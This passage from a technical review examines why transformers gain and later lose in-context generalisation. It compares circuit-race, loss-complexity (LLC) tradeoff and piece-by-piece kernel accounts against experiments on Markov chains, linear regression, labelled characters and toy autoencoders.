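The reduced network's output is a weighted average of four paths. When δ and β are both zero, attention is uniform and three of the paths compute the frequencies of single states. The fourth repeats the current state, and training quickly cuts its weight to zero. So the later circuit computes 1-Gen while δ and β are still zero, and the network can stop using 1-Gen without a competing circuit.

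A rough calculation suggests that this starting point is a saddle. Attending to the previous state is useless until the second layer looks for matches, and looking for matches is useless until the first layer has stored something to match. The loss should therefore depend on the product βδ. But this leaves a puzzle, because making both numbers negative would lower the loss just as well, and yet the networks always moved in the positive direction. A more careful calculation reveals two weak slopes:

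dβ/dt ≈ I × H / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

N is the sequence length, H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N (roughly log N), and I and F are positive numbers that depend on the chains. F is positive because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to be back in the same state two steps later, so the previous state is a weak clue to the next one. With ten states, F is about 0.08. I is positive because, if some state often follows the current one, the current state is slightly over-represented in the averages that the first layer has stored wherever that follower occurred. This gives the second layer a faint signal to match on before the first layer has learned to pick out the previous state.

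Once β and δ are no longer small, attention sharpens rapidly and the loss drops abruptly. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can therefore occur without a rare chance event or competition between strategies.

Gibson and colleagues tested the calculation in two ways. First, they redrew the second-to-last state at random, which removes the weak clue behind F. Only the growth of β could then increase δ, so they expected δ to grow in proportion to t² instead of t, and it did. Second, they predicted that the wait would grow as N/log N, so doubling the sequence length from 1,024 to 2,048 would make it about 1.8 times as long. The reduced model followed this rule, and so did a transformer that lacked its first feed-forward block and was trained to predict only the state after the end of each sequence. More sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position introduced effects that the theory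 doesn't cover.

The calculation explains why networks stop using 1-Gen, but it can't explain why they later stop using 2-Gen, because with an unlimited supply of chains there is nothing to memorise.

### Learning the memorising predictor by degree

Turnbull and Simon apply the piece-by-piece idea to the loss of generalisation itself. They studied in-context linear regression with kernel regression, a method that predicts the output for a new input z by comparing z with every training input:

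prediction = k(z)ᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y

Each input z is a whole context, with all its (x, y) pairs and the new x. K is a table of similarities between the training inputs, k(z) lists the similarities between z and each of them, y lists the training outputs, and r is a small constant. The experimenter chooses the measure of similarity beforehand, and training never changes it. This rules out feature learning, in which a network changes how it represents its inputs as it trains.

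Kernel regression is a standard simplified model of neural networks. Under suitable scaling, networks perform kernel regression in the limit of infinite width. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the kernels of common architectures as strongly biased towards simple functions.

The similarity measure and the data together determine a list of basic functions, each with a number λ. After n samples, kernel regression has learned roughly a fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of the target's component along each function, where ζ shrinks as n grows. When ζ is 0.01, it has learned 99 per cent of a component with λ = 1, but only 1 per cent of one with λ = 0.0001. As in the linear network, each component only grows. Here, though, "later" means with more samples, and the method solves a fresh problem for each n.

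With unlimited samples, kernel regression would arrive at the memorising predictor, since that is the best possible answer on the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon therefore asked in what order it learns the components of the memorising predictor. For the similarity measures they considered, λ falls as the degree of a function rises. The degree is the number of input entries that the function multiplies together. Only odd degrees matter for this task:

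- Degree one uses the new x alone.
- Degree three multiplies the new x by the sum of yx over the pairs in the context.
- Degree five and above multiply the new x by more complicated combinations of the pairs, such as products of two of these sums.

A case with a single number per task shows why degree three generalises. Suppose that the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, that the noise variance is 0.25, and that each x comes from a bell curve with variance 1. Let Q be the sum of xy over the pairs. The memorising predictor's estimate of the task is then tanh(Q/0.25), a curve that jumps from −1 to 1 around Q = 0. The degree-three approximation is the straight line in Q that best fits the training tasks, which for ten pairs is Q/12.25. On average, the estimates are:

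| Hidden task | Degree-three line | Ridge regression | Memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (in training) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| w = 0.5 (new) | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

A straight line that is roughly right at −1 and 1 is also roughly right in between, even though the network was never trained on tasks there. Higher-degree components bend the line into a step, which improves the estimate for w = 1 from 0.82 to 1 but makes the estimate for w = 0.5 much worse.

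With d numbers per task, C pairs in the context and little noise, the degree-three estimate is approximately

estimated task = m + C/(C + d + 1) × (w − m)

where w is the hidden task and m is the average of the training tasks. When d = 8 and C = 16, the estimate covers 64 per cent of the distance from the average to the hidden task. With 100 pairs, it covers 92 per cent. Ridge regression does better with short contexts, so the generalising predictor is only approximately the degree-three part of the memorising one.

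Turnbull and Simon also prove that replacing the M training tasks in the memorising formula with a bell curve of the same mean and spread turns the formula exactly into ridge regression, adjusted to that mean and spread. Apart from small errors in the mean and spread, the two predictors therefore differ only because a finite set of tasks is not a perfect bell curve. The set may be lopsided (skewness) or have more or fewer extreme values than a bell curve (kurtosis). In the theory, the full skewness first enters at degree five and the full kurtosis at degree seven.

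### Three phases

As the number of samples grows, the kernel passes through three phases. It first applies the average training task, whatever the context contains. It then learns the degree-three component and approximates ridge regression. Finally, the higher-degree components pull its estimates towards the nearest training task.

The start of the second phase involves some forgetting. In the formula for the estimated task, the weight on the training average falls from 100 per cent in the first phase to 1 − C/(C + d + 1), which is 36 per cent in the example with 16 pairs. This forgetting is unusual because the kernel keeps its degree-one component, and the new component cancels most of that component's effect.

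Reaching the second phase takes about C²d²/2 samples, or about 8,200 when C = 16 and d = 8. It takes this many because about the same number of degree-two functions come earlier in the order, and none of them helps with the task.

In the main kernel experiment, with 16 tasks, d = 5 and C = 7, the error on training tasks fell steadily and the error on novel tasks fell as predicted. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, Turnbull and Simon calculated the predicted curves from the kernel and the data alone, without fitting anything to the training runs. But the kernel experiments stopped at 50,000 samples, before the third phase, so the rise in novel-task error appears only in the theoretical curve, which they extended to 10¹² samples.

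Carroll and colleagues raised the difficulty that explaining why the general solution appears makes it harder to explain why it later disappears. In this theory, a single preference for low degree explains both. The kernel learns the degree-three component early because it is simple, and it adds the other components later because they still reduce the training error. The theory doesn't require the balance between loss and complexity to shift during training, or one solution to overtake another.

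The number of tasks, M, controls the size of the later components. Skewness, kurtosis and other departures from a bell curve shrink roughly as 1/√M, so having sixteen times as many tasks cuts them to about a quarter. If there are fewer than d + 1 tasks, they can't vary in all d directions, and the estimate stays at the training average in any direction where they don't vary.

### Transience with a frozen first layer

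Turnbull and Simon used random-feature networks to observe the third phase. These are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. They approximate kernel regression but can train on far more data. Each training step uses new samples, so sample size now increases with training time.

One such network had 8,192 random features and learned from eight tasks with d = 4 and C = 5, training on more than 3 billion inputs. Between about 100,000 and 1 million samples, the error on novel tasks dropped below that of the memorising predictor as the degree-three component grew. The error was lowest when this component had levelled off. After about 10 million samples, the degree-five component began to grow, and the error rose back towards that of the memorising predictor.

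This is the clearest evidence that transience doesn't require competing circuits. The network has no attention heads and its first layer is fixed, so no induction head can form or disappear. Its loss also has a single basin in the trained weights, rather than a separate one for each solution, which matters for any explanation based on a choice between regions of parameters.

Another experiment separated the number of tasks from their statistics. Turnbull and Simon gave a network only four tasks with d = 3, chosen to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. After about 1 million samples, the network began to learn the degree-three component, and it later solved new tasks almost perfectly. It still hadn't memorised the four tasks after roughly 800 million samples, though the theory predicts it eventually would. The long context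 of 96 pairs probably helped, because a longer context brings the degree-three estimate closer to the hidden task and shrinks the later components. This was a single run, but it shows that a network can generalise from very few tasks if they are well spread.

More tasks were needed when they were drawn at random. Random-feature networks with d = 8 did no better on new tasks than the memorising predictor when M was 4 or less. As M increased, they moved closer to ridge regression until M reached about 64.

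### Where the theory stops

The theory covers linear tasks with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that the generalising solution is a low-degree part of the memorising one in other settings, but they don't try to show it. Even for linear tasks, they only sketch a proof of the order of the components, though they checked it numerically for several kernels. Their formulas for the error also failed when each x was a single number.

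Turnbull and Simon also made the task easier for the kernel method. Ordinary kernels would need an enormous number of samples, so they built a special kernel that leaves out many of the functions irrelevant to this task. Its predictions are always proportional to the new x, which is part of the correct answer. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way given enough data, and their calculations support this, but they observed the complete rise and fall only with the special kernel. The theory also cannot predict when a transformer will memorise, because transformers learn features and need far less data, although Turnbull and Simon found that the higher-order statistics of the tasks affect transformers too.

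The separate circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced in Markov chain networks pose a different problem, because the memorising circuit isn't simply the induction head with extra parts. This doesn't refute Turnbull and Simon's claim, which is about the function a network computes. One function can be a simplified version of another even if a transformer uses different heads for each. But a transformer whose outputs pass through the predicted phases may still have replaced one mechanism with another.

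This account fits the labelled-character task least well. In the regression task, the early solution has a clearly higher loss on the training tasks than the later one, so it makes sense to call it unfinished. In the character task, copying the label from the context already solves the training task completely. The later change that Singh and colleagues found in the first-layer heads also removed part of the early mechanism, whereas learning piece by piece would have kept it and added to it.

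## Experiments that prolong, shorten or prevent transience

All three accounts can explain why a network generalises and later memorises, so observing this in more networks won't show which is right. An experiment can help if it changes something that matters in some accounts but not others. The circuit account depends mainly on how fast each mechanism forms, the tradeoff account on the loss and complexity of each solution, and the piece-by-piece account on the statistics of the training tasks.

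### Slowing a circuit without changing the loss

In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, networks learned to generalise only if the training data contained more than about 94 chains. If this threshold comes from a race, slowing the generalising circuit should raise it. That circuit needs first-layer attention to the previous state, so the researchers slowed the learning of that attention. They rewrote each attention weight A on the previous state as

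A = 0.1A + 0.9A

and treated the second part as a constant when they calculated gradients. The sum is still A, so the network's outputs did not change, but training received only a tenth of the usual signal to adjust this attention. The threshold roughly doubled.

A network counted as generalising if its induction head passed a set strength at any point in training. The researchers also trained the slowed networks for ten times as many steps, but this can't explain the higher threshold, because the extra steps only gave the induction head more time to appear.

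The tradeoff account does not easily explain this result. Since the outputs did not change, every setting of the weights had the same loss as before, so every solution kept the same loss and LLC. A formula based on those quantities therefore gives the same preference with or without the slowdown, yet many networks that would have generalised now memorised. The result is still compatible with a looser version of the account, in which loss and complexity influence gradient descent but speed matters too. The circuit account predicted the result. The piece-by-piece account allows for it, since slowing some weights can change the order in which a network learns the pieces, but Turnbull and Simon's theory does not include attention heads and so makes no specific prediction.

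The threshold moved by much less than a factor of ten, probably because the change slowed only half of the circuit. In Gibson and colleagues' theory, the time an induction head takes to form depends mainly on the matching in the second layer, which still learned at its normal rate. A check on other values of M confirmed that the change delayed the generalising circuit, as intended, without affecting how long memorisation took.

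In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorisation by labelling each sequence with the chain that produced it. The network learned a vector for each training chain, and the researchers added the matching vector to the input of the second feed-forward block, which retrieves the stored probabilities. The threshold rose about tenfold, to nearly a thousand chains. With very many chains, the induction head still formed at the usual time, so the change had not directly slowed its formation.

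The tenfold rise is harder to interpret than the doubling because this experiment also changed the model's input. A network that receives the chain's identity doesn't have to work it out from the sequence, so memorising becomes simpler, faster, and more accurate near the start of a sequence. Under all three accounts, more networks should then memorise, so this result doesn't help to choose between them.

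Both experiments concern whether generalisation appears, and neither measured how long it lasts. Slowing attention to the previous state would be a poor test of how long it lasts, because the circuit that eventually takes over uses the same attention, which is already in place by the time the network starts to memorise.

### Removing the late solution's advantage

In a 2025 experiment with labelled characters, Singh and colleagues made the drawing to be labelled identical to its match in the context. Each character still had 20 drawings with one label, so the hybrid strategy required as much learning as before, but in-context learning could now use an exact match. They did this to remove in-context learning's disadvantage in final loss, which corresponds to setting μ to zero in their toy model.

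In-context learning then appeared and stayed. The network's score on the Flip test rose to about 1, meaning that it consistently followed the context. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 12-layer network from 2023, making all three matching drawings in the context identical to the final one. The score showed no sign of falling, but this result is weaker because in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

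All three accounts predict this result. In the circuit account, there is no longer a better strategy to replace the faster one. In the tradeoff account, a simpler solution keeps its advantage if no other solution has lower loss, although nobody has measured whether in-context learning has the lower LLC here. In the piece-by-piece account, in-context learning is now a finished solution, so further training adds nothing useful to it. The result does count against the idea that competition for attention heads, or long training alone, is enough to remove a working solution.

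Identical drawings may also have helped the network learn in-context learning faster, so the experiment may have changed more than the final loss. A network trained this way never has to recognise a new drawing of a familiar character, so the ability that persisted may be narrower than the one that usually fades.

### The same number of tasks with different statistics

Linear regression allows a more discriminating test, because researchers can change the statistics of the training tasks without changing their number. Turnbull and Simon did this with the tasks' fourth cumulant. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the next two measure skewness and kurtosis. For a single number w with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth is

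fourth cumulant = (average of w⁴) − 3

For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of w⁴ is 3, so the fourth cumulant is zero, as are the third and all those above the fourth. Two tasks at 1 and −1 have a fourth cumulant of −2. But six tasks, with four at 0, one at √3 and one at −√3, have an average w² of 1 and an average w⁴ of 3, so their fourth cumulant is zero. A handful of tasks can therefore match a bell curve's fourth cumulant, but not all of its cumulants. The sixth cumulant of these six tasks is −6 instead of zero.

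Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, separately on three sets of 256 tasks. Each task had eight numbers, so the fourth cumulant was a large array with a value for every combination of four entries. Every set had a mean of exactly zero and equal spread in every direction. Two of the sets were symmetric, with 128 tasks and their negatives, which made the third cumulant zero. The researchers then adjusted the tasks in these two sets to control the fourth cumulant. The table gives the overall size of each cumulant.

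| Task set | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | What the transformer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | approached ridge, then memorised soonest |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 0 | 2.4 | generalised for longer, then began to memorise |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant almost removed | 0 | 0.002 or less | was still generalising at the end |

The piece-by-piece account predicted this order. In a symmetric set, the first component that helps on the training tasks but harms performance on new ones is proportional to the fourth cumulant. Shrinking that cumulant weakens the component. When the cumulant is close to zero, only higher-order components remain, and the network should learn those much later.

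The other accounts did not predict this result. If the time needed to memorise depended only on the number of tasks, all three networks would have begun memorising at about the same point. Wurgaft and colleagues' version of the tradeoff account comes closer to predicting the opposite. It measures complexity by compressed length, and a program for a symmetric set could store 128 tasks and flip their signs to get the rest, so memorising should be simpler for the symmetric sets. Memorising should also give a similar advantage in loss for all three sets, since the tasks are equally spread out.

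Carroll and colleagues' version is harder to judge, because nobody has estimated, for each of these sets, the LLC of a network that has memorised it. That LLC could be higher when the fourth cumulant is small. The circuit account could likewise add that a memorising circuit forms slowly when simple statistics give little information about which tasks are in the training data, but it would then rely on the main idea of the piece-by-piece account.

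The two symmetric sets give the cleanest comparison, because the random set also differs from them in its third cumulant. However, the procedure that adjusted the symmetric sets also pushed their sixth cumulant towards zero, and the third network might have memorised eventually. Still, this is the best evidence so far on what controls the end of generalisation rather than its beginning.

### Weight penalties and forgetting

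L2 regularisation, the penalty on large weights, is the oldest way of prolonging in-context learning. As Singh and colleagues strengthened this penalty in their 2023 experiments, in-context accuracy declined more slowly, until it stayed near its peak for the whole run. In-weights learning became the temporary strategy instead, rising slightly and then falling. With the strongest penalties (a multiplier above 0.0001), in-context learning faded again, but in-weights learning never developed to replace it.

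Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs smaller weights than recall does, which fits all three accounts. In the circuit account, the weight penalty can cancel the memorising circuit's advantage in final loss. In the tradeoff account, it acts against a solution that is complex in the sense of having large weights, though the LLC measures complexity differently. The two-layer linear network with components of strength 3 and 1 illustrates the piece-by-piece account. With a penalty of 0.6(a² + b²) added for each component, the strong component, which forms first, settles at 1.8 instead of 3, and the weak one, which would have formed later, never does.

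A penalty on the attention layers alone did not stop in-context learning from fading, while a penalty on the feed-forward layers, or on the image network, made it fade less. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that recall was displacing in-context learning, because other researchers had found that feed-forward layers store facts. Nguyen and Reddy later found that in-context learning faded in their one-layer transformer only if the penalty was heavier on attention. So which strategy survives depends on where the penalty is applied. But facts stored in feed-forward layers can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 network had no such layers and still lost in-context learning.

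Weight forgetting is a more direct way to act on stored associations. In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), Anand, Lepori and colleagues used it to control how much a model relies on in-context or in-weights strategies. Under any of the three accounts, a network should use its context more if training keeps erasing what it has stored, so this kind of intervention can't distinguish between the accounts. It also leaves open what happens with the hybrid. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier work, including this paper, contrasted in-context learning with recall that ignores the context completely.

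### More characters, or more room

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that adding characters to the training data raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Going from 10 to 20 drawings per character also raised the peak, but made the decline steeper. To separate the two effects, they compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each than with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. The two-layer network of 2025 responded similarly to such changes.

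This rules out the total number of drawings as the explanation, but it changes speed and complexity together. With eight times as many characters, each one appears an eighth as often, so its label takes longer to learn. The network also has eight times as many labels to store.

Making some characters much more common than others has a similar effect, unless the skew is too strong. Singh and colleagues made a character's frequency proportional to 1/rankᵃ, where the most common character has rank 1. With a = 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly, but with a = 2 it never appeared. When a = 2, the most common character accounts for about 61 per cent of the data and the ten most common for about 94 per cent, so a network can do well by storing very few labels.

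Another experiment from 2023 favours the circuit account more clearly. Singh and colleagues widened the network, using a longer list of numbers at each position, and in-context learning became stronger and faded more slowly. They then trained networks of different widths on data that could be solved only by recall or only by in-context learning. Extra width consistently helped recall but not in-context learning. If the extra width had only improved recall, in-context learning should have faded sooner. They concluded that the two circuits interfere less when they have more room. Neither of the other accounts gives an obvious reason for the slower fading.

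The type of width may matter, though. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers, in different tasks, memorisation became more common.

### Changing complexity through the data

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Patterning* was designed to change the LLC. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and two different rules fit the training data perfectly. The Nested rule accepts a string only if every bracket closes properly, as in (()). The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as ))((, and the researchers used those strings afterwards to see which rule each network had learned.

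They first estimated how the LLC of trained networks that followed each rule would change if a given training string received slightly more weight. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would be valid without their last two closing brackets. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, have two brackets too many of one kind and, when read from left to right, mostly have more closing than opening brackets so far. Both rules reject both types, so adding such strings to the training data doesn't favour either rule in final loss.

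The researchers made two new datasets and trained 100 networks on each. They expected extra "almost nested" strings to raise the LLC of the Nested solution, and extra "almost equal" strings to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count solution.

| Training data | Change in LLC | Average score (0 = Equal-Count, 1 = Nested) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
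| More "almost equal" strings | fell for both, more for Nested | 0.497 |

Adding "almost nested" strings changed the LLC as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other dataset moved the networks towards Nested, as planned, but it did so by making Nested simpler, when it was meant to make Equal-Count more complex. The researchers suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, becomes unreliable for larger ones.

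In both cases, more networks learned the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other. This supports the tradeoff account's claim that complexity influences which solution a network learns when losses are equal. But the added strings also changed the gradients from the first step of training, and may have made one rule faster to learn. The experiment did not control for learning speed, so the circuit account can also explain the result. It also did not test transience directly, since both rules reach the same loss.

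*Patterning* also includes an experiment on speed, using a language model with 3 million parameters. The researchers identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, which mostly complete a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, and changed their weight in the loss. When the weight was zero, induction heads almost never formed. When it was two or four times the usual value, the heads formed earlier and were stronger. Unlike Gibson and colleagues' slowdown, this reweighting changed the loss itself, so the experiment does not isolate speed either.

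### Separating speed from complexity

None of these experiments changes speed and the LLC independently in a task where generalisation is temporary. The Markov chain task would suit such an experiment because with 1,000 chains, for example, a network first generalises and later memorises, and Gibson and colleagues have already identified the circuits involved.

The experiment needs two sets of 1,000 chains. A network that has memorised one set should have a clearly higher LLC than a network that has memorised the other. Memorising either set should lower the loss by the same amount and take the same time when the network can't form an induction head. Researchers would train networks on each set until they generalise. In half of the networks, they would then cut the gradients of the connections that read the task vector to a tenth, leaving the outputs unchanged. Waiting until then would let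 them study how generalisation disappears separately from how it appears.

The main measurement is how long each network keeps generalising. In their strictest forms, the accounts predict:

| Change | Tradeoff account | Circuit account | Piece-by-piece account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising is slower, with the same losses and LLCs | no change | lasts longer | lasts longer |
| Memorising has a higher LLC, with the same speed and losses | lasts longer | no change | depends on the statistics of the chains |

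Slowing the memorising circuit would almost certainly have some effect, because a circuit that receives no gradient can't form at all. The result in the second row is therefore more interesting. If generalisation lasted longer on the set with the higher LLC, even though each set alone took equally long to memorise, complexity would have an effect of its own.

Finding two such sets may be difficult, because data that make a solution more complex may usually also make it slower to learn. An easier first step would be to use Turnbull and Simon's regression tasks. Their random set and their partly adjusted symmetric set both have 256 tasks, and transformers memorise them at different times. Estimating the LLC of networks that have memorised each set would show whether the set that takes longer to memorise also leads to a more complex solution.

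## Whether a Bayesian tradeoff can govern gradient training

The tradeoff account rests on a theorem about Bayesian learning, but gradient descent updates the weights of a single network step by step. Even if complexity predicts how long generalisation lasts, the account would still have to explain why a single network should move toward weights that have high probability under the Bayesian posterior (the probability distribution over weights after n samples).

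### Sample size and training time

Watanabe's theorem compares regions of parameters, each around a local minimum of the loss, and the balance between them shifts because n grows. A training run starts from one random point, moves only to nearby parameters, and spends much of its time where the loss still slopes downwards. If a barrier of high loss separates two solutions, the posterior can shift its weight from one to the other while the training run stays near the first.

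The simplest way to connect the two is to count samples. Carroll and colleagues trained on 1,024 sequences per step, so n would grow by 1,024 each step. In the earlier example, with an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, the preference switched near 54,500 samples, which these networks passed after 54 steps. But the network with 16 tasks only began to leave ridge at about step 2,600, after 2.6 million sequences. For the formula to predict a switch there, the LLC gap would have to be about 178,000 times the loss gap. Even an LLC gap of 1,000 would require a loss gap below 0.006. The real loss gap is much larger, because the memorising predictor can usually pick out one of 16 tasks from two or three pairs, while ridge needs about eight. Each training step must therefore add far less than 1,024 to n. Wurgaft and colleagues discount samples with a fitted exponent, but Watanabe's theorem does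 not provide one.

With training noise, the counterpart of n may instead be the inverse learning rate, 1/η. If gradient descent with random noise of a suitable size runs long enough at a fixed η, it visits each parameter setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−loss/η). Apart from the prior, the posterior weight is proportional to exp(−n × loss), so 1/η takes the place of n. Longer training then brings the network closer to a fixed balance, which shifts only if the learning rate changes.

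This does not fit the regression experiments well. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate throughout the first 50,000 steps, and every network that left ridge began leaving during that period. If 1/η stands for n, the rising learning rate was weakening the influence of loss just as the networks moved to the more accurate solution. The comparison is rough because the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps for each weight.

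Carroll and colleagues don't commit to either reading. They expect gradient descent to follow a similar principle, and evidence for this would be a system in which training and the posterior pass through the same solutions, preferably in the same order.

### Polygons in a small autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of this kind in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network is an autoencoder, which must reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. It has six inputs, only one of them active at a time, and two hidden units. The weights for each input can therefore be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and in the important solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

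The network has only 18 parameters, and Chen and colleagues could calculate the LLC exactly for some solutions:

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, output of zero for the sixth input | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, average value for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fixes three numbers that the plain pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to the LLC. The free energy formula then predicts when the posterior should switch from the plain pentagon to the hexagon:

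0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The solution is n = 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different values of n, the switch occurred between n = 600 and n = 700. So Watanabe's formula can be accurate at modest sample sizes, at least in a very small network.

The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, which penalises large weights. Without this constant, the predicted switch would come at about 445. Carroll and colleagues assume that such terms cancel, but here they shift the prediction by a third. Ordinary gradient descent also has no obvious counterpart to this prior.

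Chen and colleagues then trained the network by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 samples. The loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the loss values of known polygon solutions, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. Training and the posterior therefore involve the same family of solutions, and training moves from simple, inaccurate ones to complex, accurate ones. This is the strongest evidence that training and the posterior are connected.

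The order of events matched less well. Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest switch in the posterior. Some runs moved instead from the plain pentagon to the one that outputs an average for the sixth input. The formula puts that switch near n = 1,600, well after the switch to the hexagon. With the 1,000 samples used in training, it favours the hexagon over the plain pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, and the plain pentagon over the other pentagon by about 30 to 1. These runs therefore moved to the least favoured of the three solutions. The dataset also stayed the same size throughout training, so a growing sample can't have driven the changes.

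Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of transition need not correspond. They propose the weaker "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which says that whenever training moves from one solution to another, there is some sample size at which the posterior shifts from the first solution to the second. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the observed transitions. Those two were inconclusive because the predicted shifts occurred at very small sample sizes, where small errors matter most.

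This test is fairly easy to pass. The formula gives a switch at some n whenever the loss falls and the LLC rises, provided the smaller terms don't interfere. The hypothesis therefore amounts to little more than the claim that each drop in loss comes with a rise in complexity. Applied to transience, it allows a network to move from ridge to dMMSE but doesn't predict when or whether it will.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis, borrowed from chemical reaction rates, that the logarithm of the waiting time before a transition depends linearly on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 moved from memorising to generalising, and their waiting times followed the predicted trend only weakly. In 60 small autoencoders like those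 of Chen and colleagues, the trend reversed when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect transitions. The free energy difference may be the wrong quantity, since reaction rates depend on the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada had no way to measure.

### Noisy training along a set of minima

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides stronger theoretical support. It models training as gradient descent with a small learning rate and random noise that is equally strong in every direction. The network starts at a parameter setting where the loss is zero. If many such settings are connected, the noise can move the network among them while the loss stays close to zero.

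A loss of x⁴y² shows why the LLC matters. The loss is zero on both axes, but the LLC is 1/2 on the x-axis (away from the origin) and 1/4 on the y-axis. If the network starts on the x-axis at x = 1, the gradient keeps y within about √η/x² of zero. With η = 0.0001, this is 0.01 at x = 1 and 0.04 at x = 0.5, so the valley widens towards the origin. Random motion tends to carry the network into the wider part. The average drift in x is −2/x, which doubles by x = 0.5 and grows without limit near the origin. The network reaches the y-axis, where the LLC is lower, and stays there.

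Larsson extends this to any non-negative loss that is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The theorem groups the zero-loss settings by their LLC, with a second number to break ties. As the learning rate shrinks, the Dirichlet form, a mathematical description of the random motion, converges after rescaling to a separate description for each group. In the limiting motion, the network can move between groups only toward greater degeneracy. Larsson has not proved that the training paths themselves converge, or that the motions within the groups join into a single path.

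The assumptions exclude much of ordinary training. ReLU networks don't have a real-analytic loss, and the noise from random batches is not equally strong in every direction. The result also concerns a fixed dataset and a shrinking learning rate, whereas Watanabe's theorem concerns a growing number of samples. Larsson leaves the connection between the two results open.

For transience, the result supports only half of the tradeoff. It explains why noisy training would favor a lower LLC when the loss is equal, but a network that moves from ridge to dMMSE reaches a lower loss and usually a higher LLC. Larsson's theorem can also cover connected sets of local minima, but it provides no rule for weighing a difference in loss against a difference in LLC.

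The drift is also slow, taking on the order of 1/η² steps in this model, or about a million when η = 0.001. Some of Carroll and colleagues' networks approached ridge within 3,000 steps, while the learning rate was still below 0.001. Such drift is therefore unlikely to explain why ridge appears so early, though it might affect later training.

### Networks that never leave ridge

Watanabe's formula implies that as long as dMMSE has any advantage in loss, every network will eventually leave ridge, regardless of how many tasks it trains on. Carroll and colleagues found that networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge for all 150,000 steps. They consider four explanations for this but don't settle on one.

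The novel-task error reached its lowest point at about step 28,300 with 362 tasks and at about step 39,900 with 724 tasks. Both networks then had at least 110,000 more steps in which to move away, so too little training seems a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

Another possibility is that the networks had become harder to change. The LLC estimates fell late in training in every run, and earlier work on a similar transformer had found many weights shrinking to zero during such a fall. Networks near the threshold would have had to leave ridge at roughly that time. The only evidence for this explanation is that rough coincidence in timing.

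The network may also be unable to implement dMMSE well enough to beat ridge. Comparing the context with hundreds of stored tasks could be difficult, although storing them probably isn't, because 362 tasks of eight numbers each amount to 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. Capacity may play some part, since the threshold was lower in smaller networks, but even a fourfold difference in width changed it only a little.

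The remaining explanation is that gradient descent doesn't follow the Bayesian rule here. That would solve the puzzle, but it would also mean giving up the prediction unless someone can identify the rule that replaces it.

The case for a capacity limit is stronger in the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, where the estimated upper threshold is about 7,000 chains. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains contain 630,000 numbers, and the network must select among them using internal vectors with only 64 entries. The share of chains the network could memorise fell steadily once there were more than about 256, and would reach zero at about 5,000 if the trend continued. In Gibson and colleagues' reduced model of the memorising circuit, changing the task vector or the block that reads it affected the threshold, but adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs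 of states made almost no difference. They conclude that the main difficulty is turning a task vector into the right probabilities.

A capacity limit would remove the conflict with Watanabe's theorem, because the formula compares only solutions that the network can implement. If the best memorising solution has a higher loss than the generalising one, a larger n only strengthens the preference for generalising. But a network might keep its induction head and also memorise a few chains, which would lower the loss slightly, and the formula would still require it to change eventually. Gibson and colleagues' reduced model can't settle this, because it can't form an induction head.

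It is also hard to distinguish a permanent solution from one that is changing very slowly. On Gibson and colleagues' inverse-square curve, the waiting time is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, and 3,600 times as long with 6,900. They present the threshold itself only as a hypothesis. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks with many tasks may be examples of slow change, since they kept drifting towards the memorising predictor.

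A more direct test would be to build a memorising network above the threshold. Researchers could train a network with the identity of each task as an extra input, gradually remove that input, and then continue training as usual. If the network kept memorising and had a lower loss than ridge, capacity could not explain why ordinary training never produces such a network.

### Transience without rival minima

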